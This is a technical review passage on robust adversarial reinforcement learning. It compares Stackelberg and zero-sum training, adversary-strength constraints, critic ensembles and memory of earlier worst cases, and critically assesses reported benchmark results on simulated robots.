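Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, blame the simultaneous zero-sum formulation of RARL for two faults, unstable training and overly cautious policies. Their alternative, RRL-Stack, makes the protagonist the leader and also changes what the adversary wants. The protagonist still maximizes its expected return R, while the adversary maximizes

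α · (−R) + (1 − α) · V\*,

where V\* is the highest return that any protagonist could earn in the environment the adversary has created. A third policy, the oracle, trains in that environment to estimate V\*.

The second term discourages impossible tasks. Suppose the adversary can choose among three environments:

| Environment | Oracle's return | Protagonist's return | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0 |
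|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Hard | 8 | 3 | −3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, the game is zero-sum and the adversary chooses the impossible environment, from which the protagonist learns nothing. At α = 0.5, the adversary maximizes the protagonist's regret, which is the gap between the oracle's return and the protagonist's, so it chooses the hard environment. At α = 0, it chooses the easy one. As the protagonist masters the hard environment, its regret there shrinks, and the adversary has to look for another environment.

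An engineer can fix α or let the algorithm tune it. To tune it, the algorithm moves α towards the value that makes αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ shortest, where g₁ and g₂ are the adversary's gradients for the two terms. If the shortest combination is not zero, a small step along it improves both terms.

Each round of training starts by running the protagonist and the oracle against the current adversary. The protagonist then takes one step along its total gradient, using a regularizer λI and second derivatives estimated from those runs. Huang and colleagues call this update Stackelberg policy gradient, or Stack-PG. The adversary takes an ordinary gradient step, and the oracle trains until it stops improving.

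In the first experiment, a car has to merge onto a highway while the adversary sets the aggressiveness of another car. Huang and colleagues compared RRL-Stack with zero-sum training that used three adversary updates per protagonist update. After about 20 iterations, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the main lane, and the protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there. With α = 0.5, RRL-Stack's protagonist learned to cross the middle lane straight into the leftmost one. Its reward was also higher and varied less when the other car's aggressiveness ranged from 0 to 10. These results come from five trained policies per method, each tested for 48 episodes.

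The second experiment used LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land. The adversary delayed each engine command by up to 10 steps. RRL-Stack outperformed the other methods mainly at fixed delays of 0 to 3 steps. Its advantage was less clear at a delay of 4, and every method did badly at longer delays. Policies trained with α = 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, and those trained with automatic tuning did nearly as well. Policies trained with α = 0 were not robust, and those trained with α = 0.6 or 1 were too cautious.

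### Does simultaneous play cause the caution and the instability?

The highway result is weak evidence against simultaneous play. The failing method gave its adversary three updates per turn, which already approximates a follower. The adversary could also make the task impossible. If every policy fails against a blocked lane, Φ is flat, so even a leader that computes the gradient exactly can't use it to improve.

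The LunarLander results suggest that the adversary's objective, rather than the order of play, made the protagonist too cautious. At α = 1, where the game is zero-sum, the protagonist was too cautious even though it led and used Stack-PG, and changing α fixed this.

Li, Lv and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) for adversaries that alter a robot's observations instead of pushing it. Training against the strongest adversary cut the return measured without attacks by 32% to 72% on four simulated robots. They attribute this to poor local optima that the strongest adversary creates. In a small example, about a third of starting policies ended in one of these optima.

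Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the adversary to change the protagonist's action probabilities as much as possible, regardless of the effect on the return. Compared with training against the strongest adversary, this raised the return without attacks by 75% on the hopper, 104% on the walker, 156% on the half-cheetah and 113% on the four-legged ant. The worst return under six kinds of attack also rose, by 4% to 209%. They describe their method as bilevel, another name for a leader-follower problem, but their updates hold the adversary's response fixed, which leaves out the implicit term. The gains therefore come from the new objective. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) also restrains the adversary through its objective, by dividing the accumulated cost by the accumulated squared disturbance.

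The case against simultaneous updates is stronger for instability. Huang and colleagues changed only the learning rule, with α fixed at 0.5 on LunarLander, and found that Stack-PG gave steadier training and less variable results than one-to-one gradient steps or extra adversary steps. But the game at α = 0.5 is general-sum, so the other methods omitted a term that is necessary even against a perfect follower. The experiment therefore doesn't show that zero-sum training is unstable for the same reason.

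Yang and colleagues test the leader's gradient in a zero-sum game. They add it to MADDPG, an algorithm in which one critic serves both players, and train a simulated hopper against an adversary that pushes its foot. The average scores over 20 random seeds were:

| Test | Leader's gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary | 5,114 | 1,602 |
| No disturbance | 5,415 | 2,437 |
| Random forces up to 10 N | 4,928 | 1,991 |

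The hopper trained with the leader's gradient scored more than twice as much as the other hopper even without a disturbance, so much of the gain seems to come from better hopping in general. Random forces lowered its score by 9%, compared with 18% for the other hopper, which suggests some extra robustness. The difference against learned adversaries is harder to interpret because each hopper faced the adversary from its own training. The results also varied widely, with an average of 5,114 and a standard deviation of 3,333 for the leader.

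Yang and colleagues also tried the approximation that needs less computation, with ten adversary updates per hopper update. It raised the average from 474 to 522, but the increase was not statistically significant. They conclude that the total gradient works better for a similar amount of computation. However, they tested the approximation with PPO, and hoppers trained with PPO scored far lower in every condition, so the comparison also reflects the difference between the two base algorithms.

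### MAGICS

In MAGICS, a method for keeping robots safe, neither the protagonist nor the adversary uses an implicit gradient. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, make the critic the leader. Both policies learn from the critic's predictions of returns, so a change in the critic changes their behaviour, which in turn alters the critic's own prediction error. Its total gradient takes this into account:

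DL = ∇L − h₁ᵀ H⁻¹ h₂.

Here L is the critic's prediction error, and h₂ is the gradient of L with respect to the two policies' parameters. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the policies' shared objective with respect to those parameters, and h₁ measures how a change in the critic shifts the policies' gradients. The protagonist moves second and the adversary last, but both use plain gradients, with a higher learning rate for the adversary.

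The convergence theorem starts from a point where the critic and both policies meet the conditions for a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. It states that there is a neighbourhood of this point and a finite speed ratio such that, if training starts in the neighbourhood and the adversary's speed relative to the protagonist exceeds the ratio, all three networks converge to the point with probability 1. The theorem assumes that:

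- the gradients change at a bounded rate, and the critic's total gradient is bounded;
- the learning rates shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite;
- the critic's learning rate becomes negligible relative to the policies' rates;
- the errors in the gradient estimates average to zero.

An engineer can't check in advance whether the starting weights lie in the neighbourhood, or whether such an equilibrium exists. The flat directions of neural policies also tend to make H singular. Even the local claim may be too strong, since an unlucky run of noise could push the networks out of the neighbourhood. In comparable local results, Hsieh and colleagues guarantee convergence only with probability close to 1.

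Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns from fresh runs, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old runs and rewards entropy. A critic update required about 5.5 times the usual computation with A2C and 10.5 times with SAC. Approximating H reduced the SAC figure to 1.8 times, but the theorem does not cover this approximation because its error may not average to zero.

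They then played each trained protagonist against the adversaries from all three training methods. The lowest average result for each protagonist was:

| Task and base algorithm | MAGICS | Fast adversary, ordinary critic | Equal speeds, ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C (wins) | 67% | 36% | 53% |
| Pendulum, SAC (wins) | 63% | 52% | 60% |
| Half-cheetah, A2C (reward) | 968 | 285 | 336 |
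| Half-cheetah, SAC (reward) | 1,444 | 1,207 | 990 |

MAGICS's worst result was better than the other methods' worst results in every row, though only narrowly in the second. A faster adversary alone, shown in the middle column, made the protagonist worse in three of the four cases, so most of the benefit appears to come from MAGICS's other component, the critic's update. These opponents came from earlier training runs, and an adversary newly trained against each protagonist might do more damage.

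The safety version, MAGICS-Safety, replaces the sum of rewards with the robot's smallest safety margin during a run. Wang and colleagues trained it in simulation for a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, against tugs of up to 50 N. They then tested the policy on the real robot while a person pulled it from different angles. With the MAGICS policy, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under a peak force above 120 N, while with a policy from an earlier adversarial method it fell at a lower peak force. This is encouraging, but a person cannot repeat the same tugs exactly, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic's update.

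### Ties, weak followers and the choice of leader

A follower may have several equally good responses. In a zero-sum game, these all give the protagonist the same return, so ties can put kinks in Φ but cannot make it jump. In RRL-Stack, ties can make Φ jump because the protagonist's return can differ between tied responses. At α = 0.25, the easy and hard environments in the example both give the adversary a score of 5.25, but the protagonist earns 9 in one and 3 in the other. A tiny policy change could switch the adversary between them.

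A jump can leave the leader without a best choice. In an example from *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024), the leader chooses x to minimize x² + y, and the follower picks the y between −1 and 1 that maximizes xy. As x rises past zero, the leader's cost jumps from about −1 to about 1. If ties go against the leader, as they do in Huang and colleagues' definition, the cost at zero is 1, so no x minimizes the cost.

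Most convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the follower's objective is strongly convex or satisfies a PŁ condition. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) notes that when the follower's objective is nonconvex, the true best response is generally unattainable, so many methods use a local one. In robust training, the leader may then anticipate small adjustments to a weak attack but miss a stronger attack.

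Other work estimates the leader's gradient when the follower is a black box. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), for example, reconstructs the follower's reward from its behaviour. Robust training doesn't need this, because its adversary isn't a black box.

The choice of leader also depends on which policy the engineer wants to keep. Yang and colleagues trained attackers and protectors in a simulated fencing game, with ten random seeds for each of seven settings. The two best attackers came from runs in which the attacker led, and none of the top five had trained against a protector that led. These results favour giving the leader's update to the policy the engineer will deploy. However, many attackers stayed timid regardless of which player led.

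In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether a zero-sum game needs an implicit gradient. Their leader is a firm that commits to a rule for allocating stock, and the adversary chooses which customers arrive. With finitely many states and actions and randomized policies, commitment does not change the value of the game, and entropy regularization makes the equilibrium unique. Both players can then move towards smoothed best responses without differentiating through each other. On small problems, the learned policies reached 99.9% of the best guaranteed revenue. The proof is simpler because the firm sees each request before answering, whereas a robot has to act without seeing the next push.

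## What do these failures look like with neural networks, and which repairs have been measured?

Pinto and colleagues list more stable training among the benefits of an adversary, while many later papers name unstable training as the scheme's main fault. Part of the disagreement is over what "stable" means. On hard tasks such as walking, only a small fraction of ordinary runs produce a stable gait, and Pinto and colleagues wanted a method that depends less on the random seed. They trained 50 policies per task from different seeds. With an adversary, reward was higher on average and varied less between runs on the half-cheetah, swimmer, hopper and walker. Training is stable in this sense if the result depends little on the seed, which can be true even while both players are still cycling.

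The optimizers differ too. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, while most later papers use PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) or DDPG. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities, which may have kept the players from overreacting to each other.

### The strength of the adversary

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, report results that fit both sides. They trained policies with PPO from seven seeds, then changed the masses of two body parts to between 0.1 and 1.9 times their original values. The table shows in how many of the 100 mass combinations the policy failed less than 2% of the time:

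| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| RARL with dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

RARL beat ordinary training on all four bodies, much as Pinto and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues then varied the cap on the adversary's force from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, RARL's score dropped quickly once the cap passed a certain level, and the protagonist no longer learned to balance. On the half-cheetah, which is hard to knock over, raising the cap made no significant difference. The hopper's results fluctuated with and without the constraint.

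Pinto and colleagues left the pendulum out of their learning curves because it was easy with or without an adversary. With a stronger adversary, it is one of the tasks on which RARL fails most clearly. Later experimenters often choose the cap on the adversary's force to avoid this failure. For UACER, Wu and colleagues cap the force at 1.0 for three walking and running robots but at 0.005 for a pole on a cart.

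### Why the adversary gets ahead

The usual explanation is that destabilizing a system is easier to learn than stabilizing it. An adversary can topple a pole with a constant push in either direction, whereas the protagonist has to learn a suitable response to every angle and speed. If the adversary learns first, the protagonist also gets worse training data. When the pole falls after 10 time steps, a batch of 1,000 steps contains 100 falls and hardly any balancing, instead of the long stretches of balancing it would contain if the pole stayed up for 500 steps.

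This doesn't contradict the theorems that favour a fast adversary, because those rely on starting states that cover the states a good policy visits.

Wu and colleagues looked for this effect in their 2026 work on a method called RACER. They sampled 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker under ordinary adversarial training. The walker's states were widely scattered, and in many of them it had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. They then compared three adversaries over five seeds. The first pushed regardless of the walker's risk of falling, the second pushed less when the risk was high, and the third pushed more. The second gave higher returns and less variation, while the third severely destabilized training.

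This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but the adversary that eased off may also have pushed less overall, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the pushes' timing from the effect of their total strength.

RACER implements the idea by giving the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how far quantities such as torso height have passed a danger threshold. The adversary therefore loses reward by keeping the walker in danger. The game is no longer zero-sum, so its equilibrium may differ from the worst case in the original game.

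### A dissipation constraint

Zhai and colleagues limit the adversary with an idea from H-infinity control. A storage function F(s) ≥ 0 plays the role of energy, and every step has to satisfy

E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖),

where s′ is the next state, w is the disturbance and r is the signal that the controller should keep small. Stored energy can then rise only if the disturbance supplies enough of it. Adding the inequality over a run gives, in expectation,

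Σ‖r‖ ≤ λ² Σ‖w‖ + 2F(s₀),

so λ limits how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. The bounded real lemma uses an inequality of the same kind. In the one-variable system, its certificate P defines the storage function F = Px².

In training, a neural network estimates F, and both players receive a penalty for violating the inequality. The penalty gives the protagonist an extra incentive to stabilize the system and discourages the adversary from destabilizing it.

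The implementation departs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires F ≥ 0, but the network learns F from the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action. Advantages average to zero, so some are negative unless all are zero. The theorem also treats r as an error to suppress, but on the half-cheetah r is mainly a reward for running fast. The results suggest the penalty may still help, but it does not guarantee stability.

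The learned controller also flew a real quadcopter. Its tracking error was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32) but higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). Zhai and colleagues did not fly a RARL policy for comparison, so the flight shows that their policy transfers to hardware but not that the constraint was responsible.

### Enforcing stability exactly

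An older paper, *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020), uses a hard guarantee instead of the penalty. A network proposes an action, and the method replaces it with the nearest action that makes a known energy-like function decrease under every permitted disturbance. This requires a bound on the disturbance and a linear controller that already meets the guarantee.

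They compared this method with RARL on five systems. After training, they generated a separate worst-case disturbance for each controller. The average losses, where lower is better, were:

| System | RARL | Robust linear controller | Constrained network, trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance limit depends on state | unstable | 1,009 | 2,321 |
| Synthetic, limit depends on state and control | unstable | 1,900 | 1,669 |
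| Pole on a cart | 41.2 | 42.2 | 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 63.1 | 64.8 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 2.17 | 0.99 | 8.91 |

RARL also often became unstable in tests during training, while the constrained networks never did. In these systems, the limit on the disturbance grows with the state rather than being fixed, so the disturbance can grow with the motion it causes, as it does at K = −4.6 in the linear-quadratic game.

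The result is therefore good evidence that RARL gives no stability guarantee, but not that it performs poorly in general. RARL matched the robust linear controller on the cart and the quadrotor, and its loss on the microgrid was about a quarter of the constrained network's.

### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

*Taming the Adversary*, from March 2026, reviews stability constraints and argues that they add computation and need careful tuning. Its method, MMDDPG, instead has the adversary maximize the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance. A larger disturbance therefore increases this ratio only if it raises the accumulated cost by a larger proportion than the accumulated squared disturbance.

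The experiments use ten seeds and two simulated arms. On the simpler task, reaching for a target, RARL and MMDDPG both had low costs that varied little. On the harder task, pushing an object to a target, RARL's cost was higher and varied much more. The paper attributes this to an overly aggressive adversary.

However, the ratio may make the adversary nearly inactive. Suppose a run costs 1 without a disturbance and 1 + 2w² with a push of size w. The ratio is then 2 + 1/w², which is 3 at w = 1 and 102 at w = 0.1, so the adversary does best by hardly pushing. H-infinity control avoids this by starting the system at rest on its target, where the cost without a disturbance is zero, but an arm that starts away from its target has a positive cost from the beginning. The paper also suggests adding a constant to the cost to keep it positive, which would strengthen the incentive to push gently.

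Smooth training could therefore be due to a weak adversary. The tests can't rule this out because they used random pushes and altered motor settings instead of a newly trained adversary.

### Is the game unstable, or the critic?

Reinforcement learning fluctuates even without an opponent, because it relies on noisy gradients and on a critic whose predictions are imperfect. Wu and colleagues' 2025 experiments give a rare chance to compare the two sources of instability. They trained several methods from five seeds for 200 rounds and tested each protagonist every five rounds, without an adversary, under a range of masses and friction levels. Their measure of instability is the average percentage drop in return from one test to the next:

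| Method | Cart-pole swing-up | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no adversary | 60.5 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 4.5 |
| RARL | 56.4 | 3.9 | 30.2 | 6.9 |
| UACER | 17.4 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 7.7 |

Ordinary SAC fluctuated about as much as RARL, so most of the fluctuation on these tasks probably does not come from the game. The half-cheetah is a possible exception, but the difference there is smaller than the uncertainty. The cart-pole figures are especially hard to interpret because the task's reward is sparse. Returns can be close to zero, which makes a small absolute drop a large percentage.

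UACER gives each player five critics instead of SAC's usual two. It varies their starting weights and activation functions so that they make different errors, and combines their predictions as

mean + β · standard deviation.

The factor β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19, so early in training the players favour actions whose value is uncertain, which encourages exploration. Standard SAC uses the lower of its two critics' predictions to avoid overestimating returns. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the lower prediction is on average 5.6 too low.

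In the ablations, going back to using the lowest critic prediction hurt results more than using fewer critics or less varied ones, so part of UACER's benefit may come from better exploration rather than a more stable game. Running SAC with the same five critics and no adversary would help separate these effects, but the comparison does not include that run.

The theory behind UACER doesn't settle the question either. The linear-quadratic counterexamples show that RARL isn't guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, although Wu and colleagues state that UACER inherits this convergence from RARL and related methods. Their theorem covers only the critics. It assumes each critic is right on average, with a standard deviation of at most σ, and bounds their long-run combined error at 0.15σ for the paper's settings. But the average of five independent critics with normally distributed errors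 of standard deviation σ is typically off by about 0.36σ, and more training rounds don't reduce this error unless σ shrinks.

RACER treats disagreement between critics as the problem. It keeps two critics and adds a penalty proportional to

(q₀ − q₁)² / (S + δ),

where q₀ and q₁ are their predictions, S is the average size of the predictions and δ is a small constant. Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as approximately independent of the scale of the reward. But if all rewards double, the penalty roughly doubles while the critics' ordinary squared error quadruples, so the penalty loses half its relative weight. Without the division by S, both would quadruple.

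The best penalty weight is also uncertain. A weight of 10⁻⁴ gave the highest average on all four tasks. A weight of 10⁻³ did worse than no penalty on all four, yet 10⁻² did better than no penalty. This uneven pattern suggests that chance explains part of the differences.

Both papers also freeze the finished protagonist and train a new adversary against it. On the two tasks they share, the average returns were:

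| Method | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| Bounded-rationality curriculum | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

The 2026 paper reuses the baseline results from the 2025 paper but leaves out UACER, which scored higher on both tasks. For identical numbers, the 2025 paper gives the ± as a standard error and the 2026 paper gives it as a standard deviation. UACER's lead over RARL on the walker is 3.7 times the lead's standard error if the ± is a standard deviation over five runs, and 1.7 times if it is a standard error. For RACER, the ratios are 1.4 and 0.6. The evidence is therefore stronger for UACER than for RACER, although five runs are few.

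UACER's largest gain was on the cart-pole task, where it scored 335 ± 7 against a new adversary and RARL scored 107 ± 183. RARL's spread is larger than its average, which suggests that some runs learned the task while others failed completely. Wu and colleagues' version of the Langevin method scored 0 on this task, and adding the critic ensemble did not help.

### Remembering earlier worst cases

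If the players cycle, a natural repair is to keep training the protagonist against earlier opponents. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) does this for an adversary that chooses simulator settings, such as the starting state or the grip of a road, instead of pushing at every step. Its method, feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), stores each worst-case setting it finds. The protagonist then takes gradient steps on its average return over a mix of stored settings, random settings, and settings that no policy has yet handled.

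The update comes from follow the regularized leader, the family of rules that cycles in matching pennies when both players use it. Here only the protagonist uses it, while the adversary plays a best response. So and colleagues show the effect on a bilinear game. The protagonist chooses x to maximize xy, and the adversary answers with y = −1 if x is positive and y = 1 if x is negative. Let m be the average of all the adversary's past choices. The protagonist moves x by ηm per round, and for small steps the quantity

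|x| + ηtm²/2

falls at a rate of ηm²/2, where t is the number of rounds. The swings therefore die out, because each new answer changes the average less than the one before. They shrink only in proportion to t^(−1/3), however, so a tenfold reduction takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The general theorem covers only the average policy, in convex-concave games with exact best responses, and So and colleagues describe convergence for their neural policies as an open challenge.

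The adversary must also avoid impossible settings. If a car starts too fast on ice, every policy crashes and the protagonist learns nothing. FGE trains a classifier to recognize settings that some policy can survive. The simulator is deterministic, so one safe run proves that a setting is survivable, but a crash may only mean the current policy is poor.

So and colleagues compared FGE with RARL, domain randomization (which draws training settings at random), and six methods that select them. On challenging settings, FGE covered over 50% more than the best existing method. RARL made the second-largest gains over domain randomization in three of five environments, but it also failed on the most settings that domain randomization could handle. So and colleagues attribute these failures to unstable training. Training on impossible settings could also explain them, since the RARL adversary was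 free to choose such settings.

An ablation tested the role of memory more directly by removing the stored worst cases. Training then became unstable on a toy problem, and on a driving task the protagonist failed in more of the easy settings. This supports the view that the protagonist forgets earlier opponents, which one would expect from cycling.

### How close did training come to equilibrium?

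None of these experiments reports a duality gap. They use the following tests instead:

| Study | Main evidence of stability or robustness | New adversary against the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | variation in reward over 50 seeds | yes |
| Donti and colleagues | loss during and after training | yes, a disturbance optimized for each controller |
| Zhai and colleagues | number of mass combinations handled | no |
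| Wu and colleagues, UACER | drops between tests during training | yes |
| So and colleagues | share of survivable settings handled | no |
| *Taming the Adversary* | cost under random pushes, over ten seeds | no |
| Wu and colleagues, RACER | returns during training, over five seeds | yes |

The return against a new adversary estimates the protagonist's worst case, which matters most for deployment. Subtracting it from the return against the adversary used in training gives the adversary's half of the duality gap. UACER's walker earned 342 against a new adversary, so the old adversary would have been close to a best response if the walker had earned 350 against it, but far from one if the walker had earned 500. Measuring the protagonist's half requires training a new protagonist against the frozen adversary, which none of the studies reports doing.

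Training can settle reliably at a poor policy, so consistent results across runs are not enough to show that it worked. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an adversary that alters observations, the adversarially trained half-cheetah earned 1,412 ± 99 without an attack, compared with 5,048 ± 526 after ordinary training. Judged by variation alone, adversarial training was more stable, despite the much lower return. It didraise the worst return under attack from −213 to 1,079.
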